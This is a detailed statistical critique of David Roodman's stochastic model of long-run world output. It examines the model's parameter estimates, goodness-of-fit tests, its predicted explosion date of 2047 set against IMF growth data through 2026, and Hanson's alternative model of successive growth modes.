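| $100 million | 20.9 | 29% |
| $200 million | 14.2 | 1.3% |
| $1.6 billion (10,000 BCE) | 4.5 | 1.6 in 10 billion |

Shocks turn the sharp threshold into a gradual one. Favorable shocks can push an economy below it into explosive growth, and unfavorable ones can push an economy somewhat above it into decay. By 10,000 BCE, though, the world economy was so far above the threshold that, in the fitted model, it was bound to explode eventually.

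If there is no depreciation, b is zero or negative and T has no upper limit. λ then falls to zero, and explosion is certain from any starting point. The probability of avoiding explosion therefore depends entirely on δ, and Roodman's estimate of δ is only about a quarter of its standard error. The tiny probability in the last row follows exactly from the best-fitting parameters, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

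Other random growth models can also either explode or die away. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), new goods arise as combinations of existing ones, and goods can also disappear. The number of goods either falls to zero or becomes infinite in finite time, with probabilities that depend on the initial number. In Roodman's model, by contrast, output can dwindle but never reaches zero.

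The same formula gives explosion dates. For the median date, we need the λ at which F(λ; k) is one half, which is about 23.4. Solving for T gives X₀/(aλ), and converting back to ordinary time gives

t = −ln(1 − bT)/b

Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median time to explosion is about 11,500 years, which gives Roodman's date of 1527. Replacing one half with 95% and 5% shows how widely the shocks spread the explosion date, with nine in ten histories exploding between roughly 1900 BCE and 7400 CE.

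### What the convenient form leaves out

The change of variable works only because the same B determines how both growth and the shocks rise with output. If the shocks had their own exponent, X would no longer follow Feller's equation, and the exact formulas would be lost. Roodman warns that using the same B for both may lead the model to overstate or understate how random economic history has been.

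Judging by the fitted numbers, the model seems to make modern growth much more volatile than it has been. A typical shock to a year's growth in the model is about 0.5 percentage points in 10,000 BCE, 5 in 1950 and 10 in 2019. But in Roodman's own series, growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year from 1951 to 2019, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The preferred fit uses only one observation per decade after 1950, so it was not fitted to yearly growth in that period. Over decades the mismatch is smaller but still large. The shocks imply a standard deviation of about 15 points for total growth over the 1950s and nearly 30 for a recent decade, while the actual standard deviation across the six decades from 1950 to 2010 is about 8 (all in logarithmic percentages).

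Shocks in the model are also independent over time, and the forecast depends only on current output. In reality, a country often grows unusually fast after a recession because its factories and skills are still there, and a wave of inventions can raise growth for generations. The model can produce either pattern only by chance. Because a Wiener process can't jump, the model also can't represent a war or a pandemic that destroys a large part of the economy within days.

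The restriction to one variable is probably the most serious for the ancient data, because the model can't represent the Malthusian balance between population and income. Roodman's series puts world output at $198 billion in 1200 and $190 billion in 1400, after the Black Death. Since output is its only input, the model predicts slightly slower growth from 1400 than from 1200, although people in 1400 had more land per head and two more centuries of accumulated knowledge.

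Without a second variable, the model also has no stable resting point like the subsistence income in Malthus's theory. The drift in Roodman's equation is zero only at the threshold, and an economy that moves off the threshold in either direction tends to keep moving away. The model can produce slow growth for a very long time only if output starts at the right size and the shocks stay small, whereas in Malthus's theory slow growth sustains itself.

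## Estimates, robustness and goodness of fit

Roodman's fit scores each GWP figure by how probable it was, given the one before it. For example, output in 2010 was $53.7 trillion. From there, the model with the preferred parameter values gives a distribution for 2019 with a median of about $95 trillion and a 90% range from about $56 trillion to $180 trillion. The recorded figure for 2019 was $73.6 trillion, and its likelihood is the height of the distribution at that point.

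The preferred series has 35 such steps. A program searches for the parameter values that maximize the sum of the log-likelihoods at each step, weighted by date. Improving the fit at one date can worsen it at another. A lower growth rate, for example, would have made the 2019 figure more probable but the boom of the 1950s even less probable. The standard errors are based on how sharply the weighted sum falls as the parameters move away from the maximizing values.

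Roodman reports a standard error of 0.049 for B in the real data, almost exactly the spread of 0.050 in the test on simulated histories, so the standard error is about right if history followed the model. The search for the best values failed in about 3% of the simulated histories, and Kremer's method failed in about 1%. As Roodman describes the test, the simulated figures contained no measurement errors, so the test does not show how well the method works on bad data.

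### What the weights leave out

The weights, 1/(1 + 2h²), make an observation from 10,000 BCE count about a third as much as a modern one. The weights add up to about 26 over the 35 steps. The twelve steps since 1700 account for 46% of that total, and the seven steps from 10,000 BCE to 200 BCE account for 12%.

Roodman supports the formula with a rough argument. The recorded change between two dates is the real change plus the measurement errors at both ends. If the errors are independent and each has variance h²y², they add 2h²y² to the variance of the recorded change. If real shocks over the same interval have variance V, the squared gap between the record and the prediction should be divided by V + 2h²y² instead of V, which multiplies the usual term by 1/(1 + 2h²y²/V). Replacing V with y² gives the formula for the weights.

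That last replacement is crude, because V depends on the length of the interval. Between 800 and 900 CE, the fitted shocks are typically about 16% of output, so V is far smaller than y². The HYDE error range is about 50% at both dates. If we took that as the size of a typical independent error, the multiplier would be about one-twentieth, whereas the formula gives about two-thirds. One-twentieth is too low, because estimates for neighbouring centuries share many errors, which mostly cancel out of the change. Still, much of the movement in the medieval figures could easily be measurement error.

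Down-weighting an observation also leaves its recorded value unchanged. If the figure for 1 CE is wrong, the weighted fit gives the steps before and after it less influence but still treats both as real changes in output, and it uses the wrong figure as the exact starting point for the next prediction.

The fuller alternative would treat true output at each date as unobserved. The diffusion would describe how true output moves, a second equation would describe how the recorded figure differs from it, and the likelihood would average over all the true histories consistent with the record. Such a model could attribute part of an odd jump to error and part to real shocks, and its standard error for B would reflect the uncertainty about ancient output. But it would need a probability distribution for the errors, including how strongly they are correlated from one date to the next. The published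 ranges don't provide one, so a researcher would have to assume it.

### Four versions of the GWP series

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series, with or without the three observations before 10,000 BCE and with either annual or ten-yearly data after 1950. The ten-yearly versions also include the 2019 observation. Standard errors are in brackets, and output is in billions of 1990 dollars.

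| | From 1 million BCE, annual | From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | From 10,000 BCE, annual | From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.49 (0.28) | 0.73 (0.22) | 3.62 (1.20) | 1.47 (0.58) |
| B | 0.518 (0.028) | 0.630 (0.041) | 0.429 (0.042) | 0.552 (0.049) |
| δ (× 10⁻⁵) | −3.95 (1.15) | −1.03 (0.60) | −38.6 (19.8) | −3.37 (12.7) |
| σ (× 10⁻³) | 3.27 (0.44) | 4.08 (0.66) | 4.19 (0.84) | 4.57 (0.92) |
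| Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | 2060 (9) | 2041 (7) | 2073 (14) | 2047 (8) |
| Number of steps | 100 | 38 | 97 | 35 |

B is at least ten standard errors above zero in every version. Roodman also tests exponential growth directly by setting s to zero, which leaves a constant percentage trend plus shocks. In the preferred sample, the weighted data are about 25 trillion times less probable under the best such model than under the full model. The test rejects a single exponential trend across all twelve thousand years, but it doesn't compare the diffusion with a history of several exponential periods.

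Estimates of B range from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on the sample, so its size is less certain than any one of its standard errors suggests. Under the conversion formula from his theory, the implied returns to research range from −0.31 to 0.47. Constant returns lie in the middle of that range, which also includes mildly falling and mildly rising returns.

The fits that start in 1 million BCE strangely imply that economic takeoff was unlikely. With annual modern data, the threshold between growth and decay is $77 million of output a year, but estimated output in 1 million BCE is only $50 million. Under the fitted model, an economy that small had a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Of the 99 histories Roodman simulated from that starting point, one exploded within a quarter of a million years and the rest never escaped decay.

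He offers two readings. The model could be roughly right and humanity very lucky, though such luck would be less surprising than it looks, because nobody would be around to fit the model in the histories that failed. Or the model could be missing something important, as he thinks it surely is. It has no Malthusian mechanism to hold a small population steady for hundreds of thousands of years. It also applies the same parameters before and after the appearance of language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, even though language let ideas spread much faster than genes. The second reading is far more plausible, and it is a good reason to start in 10,000 BCE. However, he only mildly prefers the last column, and partly for reasons that concern the modern data.

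### Why annual data lower the scale effect

Switching from ten-yearly to annual data after 1950 lowers B by about 0.12 in the series from 10,000 BCE and delays the median explosion by 26 years. If the diffusion were the true process, the extra observations would make the estimate of B slightly more precise but barely change it. Instead, B shifts by two and a half standard errors, which is evidence that the model is wrong about short-run growth.

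Roodman attributes the lower B from annual data to the tendency of economies to return to trend. In his series, GWP fell by 0.7% in 2009 and then rose by 5.8% in 2010. Growth therefore appears to fall with size, because the larger economy of 2008 shrank over the following year while the slightly smaller one of 2009 grew fast. The diffusion includes no past trend for output to return to, so it can fit this pattern only through its four parameters. Annual data exist only for recent decades, when output is highest, so the fit gives large economies slower growth, which lowers B. Ten-year spacing reduces this effect because most recoveries are complete before the next observation.

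The size of the shocks probably also helps explain the fall in B. B sets how fast both growth and shocks rise with output, and 69 of the 97 steps in the annual version come from the period since 1950, when year-to-year growth has been very smooth. Lowering B is the easiest way to shrink modern shocks without shrinking ancient ones. In the annual fit, a typical shock to growth in an economy the size of 2019's is about 4.6 percentage points a year, compared with 10 in the preferred fit, while the shocks in 10,000 BCE are about half a point in both. If this is right, some of the fall in B is unrelated to whether larger economies grow faster on average.

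Under both explanations, the ten-yearly data are better for estimating a long-run tendency. But the problem is then absent from the preferred fit because that fit leaves out the data that reveal it.

### Changing the ancient data

To see how much the early figures matter, Roodman scaled the whole series down and then up, by a factor that depends on the HYDE error range at each date. The factor is 2.7 for 10,000 BCE, 2.1 for 1 CE and 1.01 for 2019. He also replaced his series with De Long's, ending both in 2000 to make them comparable.

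| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Ancient output scaled down | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Ancient output scaled up | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

Scaling the ancient data changes B by a little more than one standard error and moves the explosion date by three or four years. The date moves so little because, in a hyperbolic model, the time left before the explosion is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Modern data largely determine the growth rate, so an 11% change in B changes a 28-year wait by about three years.

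These two runs test only one kind of error, in which the early figures are all too high or all too low and the error shrinks smoothly towards the present. They don't test a mistake at a single date, such as a figure for 1 CE that McEvedy and Jones set too low to get a rising curve. They also don't test whether the figures are too smooth. B is robust to a general bias in the ancient data, but its standard error may still be too small.

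De Long's series gives a lower B but an earlier explosion. By the same rule, its fitted growth rate for 2000 must be much higher, at roughly 9% a year against 5% for the preferred series, ignoring shocks. This is probably because De Long allows for new goods, which raises growth after 1800. Roodman says the change of data matters more than the scaling but does not alter the picture. That is fair for B but less so for the explosion date, since the 2022 date from De Long's series has already passed. Within Roodman's own series, adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 moved the median explosion date from 2031 to 2047.

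### Population and income per person

The model suits total output better than it suits population or income per person. It assumes that a quantity grows by being reinvested in itself, which doesn't describe income per person. Roodman fitted it to those series anyway, starting in 10,000 BCE and using data at ten-year intervals after 1950. He used France to represent income at the technological frontier.

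| Series | B | Median explosion, starting from 10,000 BCE | Median explosion, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 (0.26) | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

The population estimate of B is about half of Kremer's 1.03 and close to the estimate for GWP, as expected, since population accounts for nearly all output growth before modern times. The fall in fertility since the 1960s probably explains why the median explosion year is as late as 2175 (standard error 48 years).

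Both income fits fail badly. In each, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, when people still lived close to subsistence. Recorded world income less than doubled between 10,000 BCE and 1820, then grew almost fourteenfold by 2019. Only a large B can match such a sudden surge. But an income of $400 is already above the fitted threshold for explosive growth, $266, and with a B of 1.7 growth soon becomes self-reinforcing, so the typical simulated history explodes in a little over three thousand years.

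Without the Malthusian pull back towards subsistence, the diffusion can reproduce ten thousand years of stagnant income only through a long run of unlucky shocks.

Total output rose smoothly over the long run because population supplied most of the growth until the nineteenth century and income supplied more of it afterwards. The model fits the income series poorly, and it fits population only by treating the recent slowdown as a shock. Its better fit to GWP may depend on income growth having sped up at about the time population growth began to slow. That doesn't make the GWP result wrong, since theory gives a reason to look at total output, but the single value of B describes two quite different histories combined.

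### Checking each prediction

Roodman reports that actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. In his plain-language companion essay, he calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen.

This is weaker support than it sounds. He chose the parameters to fit this one path, and the simulated histories vary enormously. Under the preferred values, about 57% of histories have exploded by 2019, which puts the actual gross world product of $73.6 trillion at about the 43rd percentile. Successive observations also can't count as separate successes, because a series near the middle in 1200 is likely to be near the middle in 1300.

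As a stricter check, Roodman finds each observation's percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. They should also be independent, so that a high percentile at one date does not help predict the next.

He tests evenness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of observations below a given percentile. He tests independence by checking whether neighbouring percentiles are correlated. The p-values below give the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the model were correct.

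| Sample | Evenness | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 0.489 | 0.007 |

Both fits with annual data fail both tests. The preferred fit passes the test of evenness, but Roodman warns that it may pass only because the sample is small. With 35 observations, the largest gap must reach about 23 percentage points before the test rejects the model at the 5% level. So two-fifths of the observations could lie in the bottom fifth of the range without the test rejecting the model.

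The preferred fit fails the test of independence. The next table shows why by applying the exact distribution, with the preferred values, to each interval since 1600.

| Interval | Median growth in the model, per year | Actual growth, per year | Percentile of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 17 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 65 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99 |
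| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 87 |
| 1940–1950 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 28 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 96 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 92 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 67 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 43 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 34 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 34 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 22 |

The percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960 onwards. Growth in the 1950s and 1960s was still well above the model's median. But the median rises every decade because output does, while actual growth stopped rising. The median overtook actual growth around 1980 and was nearly twice as high by the 2010s.

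No recent figure is extreme on its own. Even the last one, which follows nine years of growth at a little over half the predicted rate, is still at the 22nd percentile, because the model's shocks are so large for a modern economy. The problem is visible in the order of the percentiles, so a test that checks each observation separately, or only how evenly the percentiles are spread, can't detect it.

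### Fitting only to earlier data

The percentiles in the table favor the model because it was fitted to data that include the events it is predicting. The estimated B reflects the industrial revolution, which makes that event look less surprising. To remove this bias, Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier observations, then simulated forward, allowing for uncertainty in the parameters. The search often fails for early dates because there are too few observations, but it is stable from around 1500.

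The companion essay reports results for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. Output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of what a model fitted through 1700 predicts, compared with the 65th when the fit uses the whole series. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though each of those fits includes the fast growth up to the previous date. If the percentiles were independent, three in a row above the 90th would occur somewhere in a series of 14 about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

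Recent growth, by contrast, has been surprisingly slow. In the paper, Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low, while the companion essay points to four low values since 1990. In both cases, a model fitted to the earlier data predicted more acceleration than occurred.

With only 14 observations, the two runs could be due to chance. But growth rose faster than the model predicts between 1820 and the middle of the twentieth century and then levelled off, as one would expect if the economy had moved to a new growth regime and stayed there. Because growth accelerates smoothly in the fitted model, it underpredicts growth in the first period and overpredicts it in the second.

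The failure of independence directly affects forecasts, because the diffusion treats a spell of slow growth as temporary bad luck. Davidson gives the model's median prediction for growth in 2019 as 7.1%, whereas output grew by 2.9% that year in the series to which Roodman fitted the model.

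## The predicted explosion date and how certain it is

The fitted model puts the median explosion date at 2047 mainly because it has the world economy growing about 7% a year in 2020, roughly twice the actual rate.

### Where 2047 comes from

In the equation without shocks, the time left before the explosion depends only on B and the current growth rate g:

time left = 1/(B × g)

At the preferred parameter values, the 2019 output of $73.6 trillion gives a g of 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552, or 7.1%. If we round B to 0.55 and g to 7%, the time left is about 26 years, so output becomes infinite around 2045. Random shocks delay the median date by about two years.

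World output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades. At that rate, the formula gives 52 years to the explosion instead of 26. Halving B would also double the time, so a percentage error in the current growth rate matters as much as the same percentage error in B, which is estimated from twelve thousand years of data.

The model predicts 7% growth because its forecast depends on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has been growing. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. Output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, which raises the growth rate in the smooth equation from 2.2% to 7.1%.

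### Starting from the actual growth rate

Davidson reran the model after forcing growth in 2020 down to more realistic rates, and looked at when growth first reaches 30% a year, which happens a few years before the explosion. The median date for this is 2043 without the adjustment, about 2075 if growth in 2020 is 3.5%, and 2110 or later if it is 2%, which is about the recent rate in the richest economies.

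He got the 2% results with two rough methods. One multiplies the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, so that 7% becomes 2%, and gives a median of 2110. The other applies historical changes in the growth rate to a starting rate of 2%, and gives medians from 2120 to 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

The dates move so far because most of the time before the explosion passes while growth is slow. The growth rate doubles about 1.8 times between 2% and 7%, and about 1.8 times again between 7% and 24%. In the smooth equation, the first stage lasts 65 years and the second only 18, so a model that starts at 7% skips the longer stage.

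Davidson warns that his adjustments may overcorrect. If growth has been slow lately because of bad luck, it should recover by itself, and a permanent cut to two-sevenths of the fitted rate would be too severe. Still, he gives the adjusted dates more weight than the original ones as an outside view. The falling percentiles since 1960 support this choice, because in a model with independent shocks bad luck shouldn't last for decades.

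Even the adjusted versions assume that growth will accelerate. They lower the starting growth rate but keep the scale effect unchanged, so if growth no longer rises with output, 2075 and 2110 are also too early.

### The record since 2019

Seven years of growth have followed the last observation in the fit. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026). The figure for 2025 and the forecast for 2026 come from its October outlook, as reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

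| Year | World growth |
|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% |

Together these put output in 2026 about 23% above its 2019 level. Adding them to Roodman's series, which already uses IMF growth rates for its last few years, gives about $90 trillion in 1990 dollars.

Starting from 2019, the preferred fit gives a median gross world product of about $124 trillion for 2026, 69% above 2019. Its 90% range runs from 2% above the 2019 level to more than three times that level. The actual figure for 2026 is at about the 16th percentile. The figure for 2019 was at the 22nd percentile of the forecast from 2010, so growth has fallen further behind the model.

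The pandemic explains little of this. If output had grown by 3.4% in both 2020 and 2021, it would now be about 27% above its 2019 level instead of 23%.

Davidson's adjusted starting rates do much better. The next table applies the smooth equation to each of them, with B at 0.55.

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Years to explosion | Rise in output, 2019–2026 | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
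| 7% | 26 | 77% | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 30% | about 2075 |
| 2% | 91 | 16% | 2110 or later |

The actual rise of 23% is between the last two rows. Constant growth of 3% a year would produce the same rise, and seven years is too short to distinguish slow acceleration from no acceleration.

The IMF does not forecast any acceleration. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected growth well below pre-pandemic averages for 2026 and 2027. The October forecast for growth in 2027 is 3.4%, while the smooth equation, restarted from actual 2026 output, gives about 8%.

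### Why the date keeps receding

With data only up to 2000, Roodman's method gives a median explosion date of 2031. With data up to 2019, it gives 2047. The predicted wait therefore fell by only three years over those 19 years, from 31 to 28. The IMF projected growth of 3.1% for 2031, the earlier of the two dates.

Re-estimating the parameters accounts for about ten years of the 16-year delay, because applying the parameters estimated in 2019 to output in 2000 gives a median date of 2041. The other six years arose because growth after 2000 was slower than even the re-estimated model predicted.

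We can do the same for other years, keeping the preferred parameters fixed and changing only the starting output.

| Starting year | Median explosion date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2068 | 118 |
| 1960 | 2052 | 92 |
| 1970 | 2040 | 70 |
| 1980 | 2037 | 57 |
| 1990 | 2038 | 48 |
| 2000 | 2041 | 41 |
| 2010 | 2043 | 33 |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 |
| 2026 | 2051 | 25 |

Fast growth in the three decades after 1950 moved the predicted explosion date 31 years closer, but since 1980 the date has moved 14 years further away. If the model were right, new data would bring the date forward about as often as they pushed it back, but the delays now span more than four decades. Refitting the model with data since 2019 would probably push the date beyond 2051, since slow growth at a high level of output also lowers the estimated growth rate.

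Steady growth is enough to make the predicted date recede. Under the fitted parameters, the wait is proportional to y^(−B), so each year it shrinks by B times the growth rate. If output grows by 3% a year, the wait shrinks by about 1.6% a year and halves roughly every 42 years, but it never reaches zero. A forecaster who kept updating the model in a steadily growing world would therefore always predict an explosion still to come.

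### What the standard error covers

Roodman reports a standard error of 8 years for the median explosion date of 2047. This measures how precisely the data determine the median, not the typical gap between the forecast and the actual explosion, so it would shrink with more data even if history were highly random.

Shocks add a second kind of uncertainty. With the parameters fixed at the preferred values, 90% of simulated histories that start in 2019 explode between 2039 and 2059, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about six years. If we treat the two kinds of uncertainty as independent, their combined standard deviation is about ten years.

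Roodman's forecast simulations combine random shocks with uncertainty about the parameters. Each simulated history uses its own set of parameters, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around the estimates. This is better than using a single set of values, but every history still follows the same equation, with the same kind of shocks and the same link between output and growth.

A full Bayesian analysis would start with probabilities for several models and for the parameters of each, and revise them according to how well each model explained the data. Its forecast would average over the models that remained plausible. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, takes the model as given, so its standard errors leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

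The evidence so far suggests that this omission is large. The median date varies from 2041 to 2073 across Roodman's four versions of the GWP series, a range four times the standard error. Adding only two observations shifted the date from 2031 to 2047, which is twice the standard error.

### The probability of never exploding

Under the fitted parameters of Roodman's preferred fit, the probability that output, starting from its 2019 level, will never explode is about 8 in 10^70. The probability of reaching 2100 without an explosion is about 1 in 200,000.

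The reported standard error for the first probability is about 50 times as large as the probability. Roodman calculates this error with the delta method, which assumes that small changes in the parameters change the result roughly in proportion. That assumption fails badly here. Raising depreciation by one standard error multiplies the probability by about 10^16, to only about 10^−53. If depreciation is zero, which is well within the margin of error, the probability is exactly zero.

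The probability of never exploding also depends on the starting point. The table gives this probability for all four fits, starting from estimated output in 1 million BCE ($50 million), 10,000 BCE ($1.6 billion) and 2019.

| Data used in the fit | From 1 million BCE | From 10,000 BCE | From 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 97.8% | about 10^−18 | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 61% | about 3 × 10^−8 | 7 × 10^−44 |
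| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | almost 100% | 14.6% | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 91% | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 8 × 10^−70 |

The three earliest observations affect the chance of never exploding much less than Roodman's reported probabilities suggest, because he calculates each fit's probability from that fit's own first observation. The reported chance is 1.6 in 10 billion for the preferred series, 61% with the three observations added, and 97.8% with annual modern data added as well. Adding the three observations also moves the starting point back by almost a million years, to an economy about one-thirtieth of the size. From that earlier starting point, the preferred fit gives a 91% chance of never exploding.

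Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures for the seventy years after 1950 has a larger effect. With the same ancient data and the same start in 10,000 BCE, it raises the estimated chance of never exploding from 1.6 in 10 billion to 14.6%, so the model no longer implies that economic takeoff was almost inevitable in the Stone Age. The standard error of the 14.6% figure is 55 percentage points, so the true chance could be almost anything.

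The last column shows that an explosion is practically certain under all four fits, even though the probability of avoiding one differs between them by up to 110 orders of magnitude. This result comes from the form of the equation, which has no term for falling birth rates, scarce resources or a limit on how fast inventions can spread. With output this far above the threshold, only an extremely unlikely run of bad shocks could therefore prevent an explosion.

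### Allowing for a change in the growth process

A forecaster can allow for those missing causes by giving some probability to a change in the growth process. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth no longer follows the fitted equation, and that the new process cannot explode. Then

probability of never exploding = 0.9 × (8 × 10^−70) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%

The first term is negligible, so its exponent of −70 has virtually no effect on the answer, which depends almost entirely on the chance that the process has changed. If the new process itself had a 30% chance of exploding, the answer would be 7%.

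The median date is less sensitive at first. A 10% chance that growth follows a changed process that can't explode delays the median by less than a year. At a 40% chance, the median is about 2053. At 50% or more, there is no median date, because growth never explodes in at least half of the possible futures.

Roodman is wary of declaring a complete break with the past, since one process for all of history is a simpler hypothesis than several. That caution is compatible with giving a break a 10% chance, and the years since 2019 are a reason to raise that figure. One alternative to the fitted process is steady growth averaging 3.3% a year, the IMF's figure for 2008 to 2017, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in total growth over seven years. The recorded rise in output from 2019 to 2026 is about eight times as probable under this alternative as under the preferred fit. By Bayes'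 rule, if steady growth started with a probability of 10% and the fitted process with 90%, the probability of steady growth rises to almost half.

Some of that eightfold advantage arises because the fitted model exaggerates modern shocks, which spreads its forecast so widely that no particular outcome is very probable. A model with smaller shocks and a slower acceleration, like Davidson's 3.5% version, would be at much less of a disadvantage. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion date of 2047 than against any future acceleration.

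### Infinite expected output

The model's average forecasts are even harder to use than its probabilities. Expected output is the probability-weighted average across all possible histories. In the fitted model, output that becomes infinite stays infinite, so any chance of an explosion by a given date makes expected output for that date infinite. Starting from 2019, the chance of an explosion within a year is about 1 in 10^240, which is enough to make expected output for 2020 infinite.

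Average output is infinite even without the histories that have already exploded. Among the rest, the chance that output exceeds some very high level y falls roughly in proportion to y^(−B). With a B of 0.55, output is only about 13 times less likely to exceed a level 100 times as high, so extreme outcomes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The average would be finite only if B were greater than 1.

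Any forecast that includes the model, even with a weight of 1%, also has an infinite average. In a cost-benefit analysis based on average future income, that 1% would outweigh everything else. Capping output would make the average finite, but its value would depend mostly on the cap. Medians and percentiles avoid this problem because they don't depend on how large the largest outcomes are.

For those measures, a small weight on the model has a moderate effect, mostly in the upper tail. Roodman appeals to the Bayesian principle that a forecast should use all available information. A forecaster might give the fitted model a 10% weight and otherwise be sure that growth will stay near 3%. The model gives a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% by 2043, so the combined forecast gives a 5% chance, while the median growth forecast hardly changes. With the same weight on Davidson's 3.5% version, the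 combined forecast gives a 5% chance of 30% growth by 2075.

This argument holds only if the model deserves some weight, and the calculation doesn't show how much. A forecaster who gives the model a 1% weight gets a 1 in 200 chance of explosion by 2043, which is still far higher than most conventional forecasts would imply.

### A forecast from one century of data

The econometricians Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson made almost the opposite choices from Roodman in their model for forecasting income over the next century. They used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, while Roodman used total world output since 10,000 BCE. Their model represents each country's income as a shared global trend plus the country's own slow-moving departure from it, and high income does not cause growth to speed up. Their forecasts are Bayesian and allow for uncertainty about the parameters,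 but like Roodman's, they depend on the assumed form of the model.

The data are far better than any for the ancient world, and they cover many countries, so the model can estimate how quickly poorer ones catch up. Even so, its forecasts of income a hundred years ahead are very uncertain. They cover income per person, so forecasting GWP also requires a population forecast.

We can't use either model to settle how likely an explosion is. Müller, Stock and Watson left out the feedback that would make income infinite at a finite date, so their model rules out an explosion. Roodman included that feedback but left out everything that could weaken it, so in his model an economy as large as today's is practically certain to explode.

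The choice of period matters almost as much. Income growth in the leading economies had largely stopped accelerating by 1900, so a series that begins then shows little of the earlier acceleration. Adding more countries doesn't make up for the missing centuries. The 113 national records contain a lot of evidence about catch-up, but they all share a single global trend and cover little more than a century of it.

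## One accelerating process or several growth regimes

Many economic historians divide long-run growth into separate regimes. In their accounts, people foraged, then farmed, then industrialised, and each way of life had its own typical growth rate. On this view, the long-run series steepens because the world has switched to a faster regime two or three times, and growth need not accelerate within a regime. The fairly steady growth since 1960, which is unlikely under the diffusion model, would be normal for an industrial economy.

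The two readings give different forecasts. If the scale effect B has been above zero throughout, higher output by itself brings faster growth. If growth comes in regimes, the economy can double several times at about the same rate until something starts a new regime.

### Hanson's exponential modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) presents the most detailed regime model. Hanson took De Long's preferred output series and replaced its earliest population figures with 10,000 people two million years ago and 500,000 around 750,000 BCE, which gave him 54 observations.

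His simpler version adds up several economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each c is the size of that economy at a reference date. A fast-growing term starts out negligible, eventually overtakes the slower ones, and then largely determines the growth rate of the total. Hanson chose the values by least squares on the logarithm of output and used four terms because three fitted visibly worse.

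He could not interpret one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly. In the version he prefers, he dropped that term and joined the other three with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. In general, the growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weight y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. The larger a is, the faster that weight rises from near zero to near one.

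| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Uninterpreted | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. At those values, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three farming doubling times. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy industrial doubling times. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

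Both versions have eight free parameters. The sum has four sizes and four doubling times, and the CES version has three of each plus two values of a. By Hanson's measure, the average error is 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the CES version, and 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004.

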